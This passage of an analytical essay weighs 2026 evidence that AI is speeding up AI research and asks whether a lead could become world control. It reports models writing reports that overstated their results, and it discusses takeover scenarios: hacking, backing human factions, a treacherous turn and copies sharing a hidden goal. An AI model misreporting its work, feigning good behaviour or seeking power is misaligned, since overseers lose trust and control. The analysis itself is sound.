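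Some of these problems would shrink if AI companies published figures they already have, such as the computing power behind their recent models and the division of their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Others need experiments, and Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, scarce computing power would be a minor obstacle, and the estimates of r from counting papers would be a better guide. If results rose and fell with the budget, an explosion from software alone would be unlikely at any plausible r.

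Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labour as well. Since this is expensive with human staff, they suggest using AI researchers instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they make decisions about staff and computing power every year.

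Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work well in successively larger ones, which would show directly how far small experiments can replace large ones. The most informative version would end with a model as large as the newest ones, which only a few companies have enough computers to train. Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much progress came from better algorithms and how much came from better training data. If most of it came from data, they would think an explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce good data themselves.

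## What measurements from 2026 show about AI speeding up AI research

The published estimates of the returns to research effort are too close to the threshold of 1 to show whether automated AI research would accelerate. But companies already use AI for much of this research, so their progress is another source of evidence. In 2026 an outside group spent eleven weeks examining one leading company, and two others published figures about their own work.

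### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The outside group was METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Its staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

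The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
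| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from changing an assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's pace has hardly changed since 2025, while 2.9 would mean that it makes nearly three years of its former progress every year. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

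Each point on an index of this kind represents a percentage gain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one point on Epoch AI's version corresponds to software that is roughly 15% more efficient. If a company doubles the number of points it gains per year, the factor by which its software improves each year is squared, so a threefold improvement becomes a ninefold one. A steady pace of 1.9 would therefore mean faster exponential growth, but growth would be hyperbolic only if the pace kept rising.

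METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of their ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

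If AI is responsible for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the rise is only to 1.4, the same share makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The 80% is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, the information a reader of the growth models would most want.

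Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their own work. METR kept control of its conclusions, took no payment, and had the right to say where redactions mattered. But METR did not use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

The redactions make the result hard to verify, but they give no reason to think it is too high or too low. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it might have wanted a high figure to show investors that its research was accelerating. It also had a reason to want a low figure, since its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this threshold as met when progress is twice as fast as the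 best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of automated research. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its February models was very low, but called the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from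 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the early 2020s. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, eight times as much of it would still imply that AI had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

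Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. These speedups show AI improving the process that makes AI, though on a task where a computer can score the result.

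Anthropic also found that the share of its research work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. The remaining work is probably harder to hand over, since people tend to delegate the easiest tasks first.

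Surveys of researchers give much higher figures. By October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In April the company had reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. In a METR survey published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, and gives tentative reasons to doubt even the estimates of value.

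Experiments that compare work with and without AI would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers refused to join its study because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low, and METR called the remaining data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

OpenAI has published more about what its agents fail to do. In September, it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two reports, that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 times the working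 time need not mean 3.1 times the research. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more computing power. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human help. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success rates.

OpenAI published the second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs and 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives up to $23,000 for the heaviest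 users. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much on something useless. However, the large difference in success rates between tasks is a reason to expect bottlenecks, and OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than these measures.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

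In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim and the October report could both be true if AI had begun to matter in the weeks between them, or if he used the term for any help AI gives its developers. The October report deserves more weight because it includes a measurement.

Google's result counts against the view that capable models alone are enough to start the feedback loop, because Google has some of the best models in the world. Perhaps Anthropic gives its AI more independence, or has models better suited to research. Anthropic might also have sped up mainly for reasons that METR underestimated, such as hiring. The evidence of a twofold speed-up so far comes from one company, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

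### Where AI still fails as a researcher

AI could double the speed of research without being able to do all of it, and the growth condition r > 1 applies only once AI does all the research. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could develop a training method as good as a recent one invented by people, which the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence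 of an ability to invent.

The experiment that Salvaggio cited against recursive self-improvement had a similar outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

These tests covered only one new training method and two research questions, which is too little to show how often AI would succeed across a whole field. A company could also run thousands of attempts and keep the best, but that would help only if somebody could tell which were good. The exaggerated reports suggest that the agents would not judge their own work reliably, so people would still have to check it.

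METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgement to its tests, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Salvaggio's argument that recent progress comes largely from training on problems with checkable answers.

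These failures may not be permanent. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, and some abilities that AI lacked a year ago are now routine. But Epoch AI's test and METR's tasks cover the part of research that would limit progress once AI had taken over the rest, and nobody has yet measured how fast AI is improving at that part.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

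METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, describes tasks by how long they take a person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or can replace a person for that long.

In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew a little over threefold each year. Newsroom America gives a more recent doubling time of four months, which is eightfold growth each year. METR's November update, whose tasks now include longer and more open-ended work, shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

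The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was so uncertain that the upper limit was 2.3 times the central value. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also need not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The same problem of scale weakened Thorstad's evidence from chess ratings.

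The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures on how often AI completes tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's calculations imply an 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The horizons expected from METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

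Naam's figures show that METR's tests are a poor guide to reliability in an ordinary office. But Naam's figures are sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the jobs that employees give to AI are unclear or impossible, no model will reach 80% success at any task length. OpenAI's agents look much better at the 50% level, since they complete almost half of tasks that take two to four hours. METR's tests have the opposite bias, because METR mostly chose tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

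One also cannot infer research speed from the horizon alone, because one would need to know how long people spend giving instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work (METR, 2026). The trend is good evidence that AI can do more of the work each year, but one cannot reliably use it to estimate how much sooner the next model will arrive.

### A one-time speed-up or a compounding one

METR's finding that the pace of progress doubled fits several possibilities. Anthropic might have made one large jump and then returned to its old pace. It might have permanently moved to about twice its old pace. Or each improvement might raise the pace again, as an intelligence explosion requires.

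Public models alone give some support to the idea of a single jump, because most of the change seems to come with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have produced the jump by using more computing power than usual to train a larger model. If so, later models would fall back towards the old trend. METR could test this because it saw the scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including the latest internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9. The newer models stayed on the faster path, which makes a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

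A lasting change could still have a cause other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found earlier in 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A better training method can speed up progress for a few years without any feedback loop. METR thinks such causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and much less by October 2026.

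To tell a steady speed-up from a compounding one, researchers have to check whether the pace keeps rising. The following table starts from Anthropic's recent pace, at which one calendar year brings as much progress as two years did before. It divides the next ten years' worth of progress at the old pace into five two-year blocks, and shows how long all five would take depending on how each block changes the pace. The numbers are illustrative.

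| Effect of each block on the pace | Time for the next block | Time for all five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 6 months | just under 1 year |
| Raises it by 20% | 10 months | 3 years |
| Leaves it unchanged | 12 months | 5 years |
| Lowers it by 20% | 15 months | about 10 years |

The outcome in the top row would be obvious within months. If the pace doubled with each block, Anthropic would gain as many points on its index in the next half-year as in the whole of the last year. A 20% rise would take much longer to distinguish from no rise, because METR's present estimate has an error far larger than 20%. Benchmarks also stop showing improvement once models get nearly everything right, which could hide an acceleration. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run until January, so the first scores of 2027 may be hard to interpret.

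Researchers could also measure the feedback loop directly by repeating Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much each additional point on the index raises research productivity. If companies published this figure every few months, along with their staff numbers and computing power, outsiders could see whether it was rising from 9% towards the 15% at which the loop would sustain itself, without waiting for the rate of progress to change.

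### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

Cotra starts from the observation that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from growing computing power as well as better software, and computing power has not been growing faster than before. Software alone therefore has to make up the difference. If c is the yearly growth from computing power and s the yearly growth from software, software has to speed up by a factor x such that

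c + xs = 2(c + s), and therefore x = 2 + c/s.

If software and computing power contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software contributes twice as much as computing power, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because some of the acceleration may have other causes.

Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally (ε = 0.5 in Ho and Whitfill's formula), increasing research effort two to three times without more computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that researchers may now be doing about ten times as much work, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

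That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several plausible assumptions would have missed the staff's figure. With Ho and Whitfill's own weight of two thirds for computing, for example, the same calculation gives a range of 8 to 27. The polls also only counted emoji reactions on the company's chat system. The main point still holds, because under any such formula, doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling labour.

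Cotra then supposes that the acceleration compounds, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, much as in the top row of the table above. This extrapolation requires the returns to research on automated software to stay above the threshold (r > 1) for long enough. METR's data can't establish that, since they show only one increase in pace.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* drew a similar conclusion from METR's work. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. They reached this date by several methods,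 including one that extrapolates the rising share of Anthropic's work that is lightly supervised. Some methods assume no further acceleration, so a superhuman researcher could arrive soon even if an intelligence explosion did not follow.

Davidson (2026) helped develop the growth models. In *Updates from METR report*, posted on 12 November, he strongly revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion afterwards. He divides the loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour provides more effective research, and more research provides better models. METR's findings suggest that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.

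Computing power could limit the second step. If most of the doubling came from AI labour, labour can partly replace experiments, which counts against Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra computing power. But a shortage of computing power could still become serious when labour has grown a hundredfold instead of tenfold. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, a hundred times the labour would make research less than five times as effective. Progress might also depend on algorithms that help only in ever larger training runs.

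However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR's judgement is significant because its staff saw the evidence, but it covers only one year and the bottlenecks they could foresee. The tests of research judgement suggest that another bottleneck may appear later, when AI can do nearly all the engineering but people still have to decide what is worth doing.

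Cotra also reasons from scores on well-specified tasks to superintelligence, which would have to exceed people at poorly specified tasks too. If AI keeps getting better at mathematics and programming but improves slowly at judgement, the index could rise sharply while the systems still needed human direction. Cotra's scenario is possible on the available evidence, but it makes the most favourable assumption at nearly every uncertain point, so one year is better treated as an early date than as the expected one.

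### How far the data support the growth premise

There is now evidence for the feedback loop that Good and Bostrom described. In Bostrom's eighteen-month model, a system that makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its human designers could alone contributes 0.7 times as much as they do, slightly below the crossover, where the two contributions are equal. Critics can no longer say that self-improvement is only a thought experiment, and Thorstad's complaint that advocates offer almost no evidence is much less true than in 2024.

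No measurement from 2026 shows growth that keeps accelerating, as the hypothesis requires. One company's scores have risen at a faster rate for about a year, but that rate may be only 10% higher than before, and Google reported no change in its own trend. The growth premise in the argument about catastrophe requires roughly a thousandfold gain in capacity, or ten doublings, and a feedback loop that works now could weaken well before the tenth.

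After the 2026 data, a large burst of progress looks considerably more likely than it did a year earlier, and an intelligence explosion looks somewhat more likely. Davidson still thinks the question of an explosion "could go either way". He also expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast even without further acceleration, and doubts the world could cope with that pace.

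## Whether a lead in AI would become power over the world

If one company's AI began to improve explosively, the company would still have to turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to control the world. It could fail because rivals kept up, or it might have by far the best AI and still be unable to make anyone obey.

### How growth changes the value of a lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build in the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. Some countries took decades to catch up with the leader, but the nearest rival was never more than about five years behind, and in one case it was a month behind. Bostrom inferred that if a takeoff lasted days or weeks, two projects would almost never go through it at the same time. If it was of moderate length, he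 thought there could easily be either one project or several taking off at once, and if it lasted decades, there would probably be several.

Even if two takeoffs overlap, the leader may finish far ahead. Bostrom imagines a case in which the runner-up starts six months after the leader, and each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and only three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the runner-up reaches the crossover.

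The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later. If capacity doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capacity is always larger by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time)

If capacity doubles every 18 months, a three-month lead gives the leader 2^(3/18), or about 1.12, times the capacity of its follower. With steady growth, the leader is still about 12% ahead decades later. Steady growth can make a short lead valuable only if it is very fast. If capacity doubled every month, a three-month lead would give the leader eight times the follower's capacity.

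In Bostrom's explosive model, capacity reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. A three-month lead therefore gives the leader a growing advantage in capacity. The table shows both projects' capacity as multiples of the leader's capacity at its crossover.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival three months behind | Leader's advantage |
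|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| 17 | 25 | 6.0 | 4 times |
| 17.9 | 259 | 7.9 | 33 times |

When the leader reaches a thousand, the rival is at about eight. But the rival is only three months behind, and it will reach a thousand too unless something stops it. The leader has three months to do something permanent, such as disabling the rival's project.

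The numbers are less extreme in Chan and colleagues' forecast, in which AI comes to advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. When the leader reaches that pace, its software is about 11 times as efficient as that of a rival three months behind on the same curve. If the leader had a tenth of the world's AI computers and everyone else were three months behind, it could run more AI workers than all the others combined. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. These figures show how a modest lead could become very large, but whether it would be decisive depends on what the extra AI workers could do in three months.

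### The leads of 2026

The top AI companies are now very close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch AI's capability index, and that Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google closer to the top than at any time since February.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind proprietary ones. Epoch AI put their average lag in early 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

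The gap is larger in hacking, the ability that might matter most in a conflict. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did half a year or more earlier. Hacking is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and it depends less on the physical world than most of the others.

At today's pace, these leads give little advantage. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume at the start of their forecast, a three-month lead means having software 1.6 times as efficient as a rival's. The rival could make up for that by buying 60% more computers.

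However, all these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers can also study a released model and learn from its output, and they would lose this help if the leader stopped releasing its best models. A company that thought it was entering an intelligence explosion would have good reason to stop. The figures therefore show that leads are short while companies compete for customers, but they are much weaker evidence about how long a lead would last if the leader kept its best models private.

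### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how innovations spread

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Hanson argued that AI would improve through many innovations from across the economy. These would spread as other innovations do, so the whole economy would grow faster and no single project would pull far ahead.

Yudkowsky later described such a world. AI systems would be similar enough to exchange improvements. Most of each system's progress would come from work done elsewhere, and a developer would earn more by selling a discovery to everyone than by keeping it. Projects that fell behind would catch up easily, much as China's economy grew by about 8% a year while Australia's grew by 3%, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. By the time any project had solved 90% of a hard problem, another would have solved at least 88% of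 it.

Hanson's view rests partly on his nine years as an AI researcher. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, he wrote that he had never seen a choice of overall design make a huge difference, and that it mattered "a lot less than getting lots of detail right". To become much better at learning, he argued, a project would have to improve at hundreds of particular kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small group. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes this passage and adds an argument from the AI writer J. Storrs Hall that an AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their machines and natural resources, to make itself a world power. Hall thinks it would do better to specialize and trade, as most ambitious people do.

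Yudkowsky answered that countries keep pace with one another because they share innovations, and that this sharing can fail. For example, human ancestors moved further ahead of chimpanzees because their useful new genes never reached the chimpanzees. He also questioned whether a developer would want to sell its innovations. In an example he calls too extreme to be plausible, a simple trick leads to superintelligence within five seconds. No rival would happen to find the trick in the same five seconds, and no price would be worth accepting, because the discoverer could take everything by keeping the trick secret. He argued that if the returns to self-improvement are large enough, one project wins almost regardless of how innovations usually spread.

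He conceded to Hanson that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", because chess programmers had made faster progress once they shared their code.

As Yudkowsky expected, the AI industry of 2026 has only a few leading projects, and they keep their best methods secret. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are an example. But Hanson has been closer to the truth about leads so far, because the leading systems have much in common and the small gaps between them suggest that ideas still spread quickly.

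His argument gets weaker as AI takes over research. Grace points out that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar rate. She also remarks that a lone inventor of writing should have shared it rather than hoarded it to seize power, because writing is of little use to one person and the inventor would have gained far more from what other people wrote. But a company with millions of capable AI researchers would depend much less on other people's discoveries.

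Christiano's objection about size has also become weaker. He estimated that a project with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, and that even this would give it only a modest share of world output. A company that spends $50 billion a year would reach the same size by becoming 200 times as productive. That is still an enormous increase, but companies have closed much of the original gap by attracting investment.

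### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even a very large lead in capability would give its holder control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to change the world around it. A system gets power from what people connect it to and allow it to control, so people can limit its power even if they can't limit its capability.

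Narayanan and Kapoor also separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of adopting them. Their best-known example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy similarly, over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

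Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to test whether AI could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart report that the answer was "not yet". These were office tasks that involved no machinery or regulators, and Epoch AI's staff know the technology extremely well. METR's May survey, which found larger gains in speed than in value, is similar evidence.

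Rules and physical processes can cause further delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect extremely rapid progress, but they give an example of such a delay in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In 2020, advisers to the American drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even if an AI system had designed the vaccine in an afternoon, the trial would still have taken months, and the wait for the meeting would have been just as long.

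But adoption has been very fast inside AI companies, as the jump in lightly supervised AI research at Anthropic shows. Anthropic could use its own AI without persuading a hospital, satisfying a regulator or rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for the economy as a whole but weak for a company using its own AI, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with the *AI 2027* forecasters. One was that a sufficiently strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. So Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bostrom's side partly about whether such systems will arrive soon, and the evidence about ordinary products can't settle that.

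### Power without customers

Slow adoption would protect the world only if the leader needed other people to adopt its AI. A superintelligence might not need wide adoption if it could break into computers, earn money on financial markets or design a new weapon. Slow adoption would even help an attacker, because hospitals, banks and power companies that take years to adopt AI will also take years to use it to defend themselves.

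Commenters on Grace's post discussed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and conquered an empire of millions. Other commenters objected that European diseases had killed huge numbers of people, and that the local rebels who joined the Spanish far outnumbered them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, replied that an AI system would also have help from discontented people. A takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

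The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas show that a small group can win a great deal of power by exploiting other people's conflicts. They are weak evidence that better technology alone would be enough, because the Spanish were also immune to the diseases they brought. The Aztecs and Incas had no warning, whereas governments today know that AI could be used against them and already have capable AI of their own.

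Hacking also has limits as a route to world control. It could give an AI system money, secrets and more computers, and it might shut down a country's electricity. But to govern a country, the attacker would have to make people obey after the attack, when soldiers still have rifles and engineers can disconnect machines. It could do great damage in a three-month window without gaining control. Gaining control would be much easier if the attacker had its own robots.

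### Technological and industrial explosions

AI could try to remove the physical bottleneck by improving robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, which they call a technology explosion. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. When AI's total catches up with humanity's, total research effort will start to grow far faster than it ever has.

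MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest speed-ups in mathematics, computer science and work that relies on simulations. They expect smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, because these fields need slow or expensive experiments.

They then expect an industrial explosion, meaning extremely fast growth in physical production. Factories now need human workers, whose number grows slowly. If robots could do nearly all the work of building factories, and those factories made more robots, production could drive its own growth, as AI software does in models of an intelligence explosion. If a country's automated industry started at 0.1% of the world's present industrial output and doubled every year, in ten years it would produce about as much as the whole world does now.

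This is a good answer to the claim that AI would remain dependent on human industry for many decades, but it does little to show that a short lead would be decisive. If automated industry doubles once a year, a rival three months behind always has 84% as many robots and factories as the leader. The industrial explosion would give one side a decisive advantage only if its lead lasted for years or if robots and factories could double in weeks. Bostrom himself expected growth that depends on building things to take longer than growth in software.

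Large automated industries are also hard to hide. Rivals could see the construction by satellite and would have time to build their own factories, impose an embargo or threaten war. A leader that wanted to win through industry would therefore first have to use its software advantage to stop them from responding.

### Power that people hand over

Armies and governments might put an AI system in charge of weapons or electricity grids because each feared falling behind the others. The system would then have power without having to win it, as in gradual disempowerment.

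Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would put an AI system in charge of anything so important until it had performed reliably in less important jobs. People usually treat new machines this way, and this precaution would prevent many accidents. It would not detect a system that behaved well because it was waiting for more power, a scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. It would also provide less protection in a war or an arms race, when commanders may accept a risky system rather than lose.

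Grace points out that an AI program might do more work than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because its copies would belong to thousands of owners with different aims. The company that made it would have sold a product to the world without gaining power over its buyers. This is what usually happens with new technology, and it is a good reason not to treat a large market share as control.

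Distributing copies of a model among rival owners is reassuring only if the copies serve those owners. If training had given all the copies the same hidden goal, they might act together despite their owners' rivalry. The model would then have a decisive advantage even though no company did, and short leads between companies would not prevent this. This could happen only if people adopted AI widely and alignment failed, so slow adoption does protect against it.

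### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which is probably the closest any country has come to a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom notes that prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike against the Soviet Union. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the monopoly ended before either force or agreement had produced a world government.

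The American monopoly on atomic bombs may not have been decisive. A reader in Grace's group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it might have survived losing a few cities. If the first atomic bombs were not enough to rule the world, a lead in AI would have to provide something much more powerful, or at least much cheaper to use.

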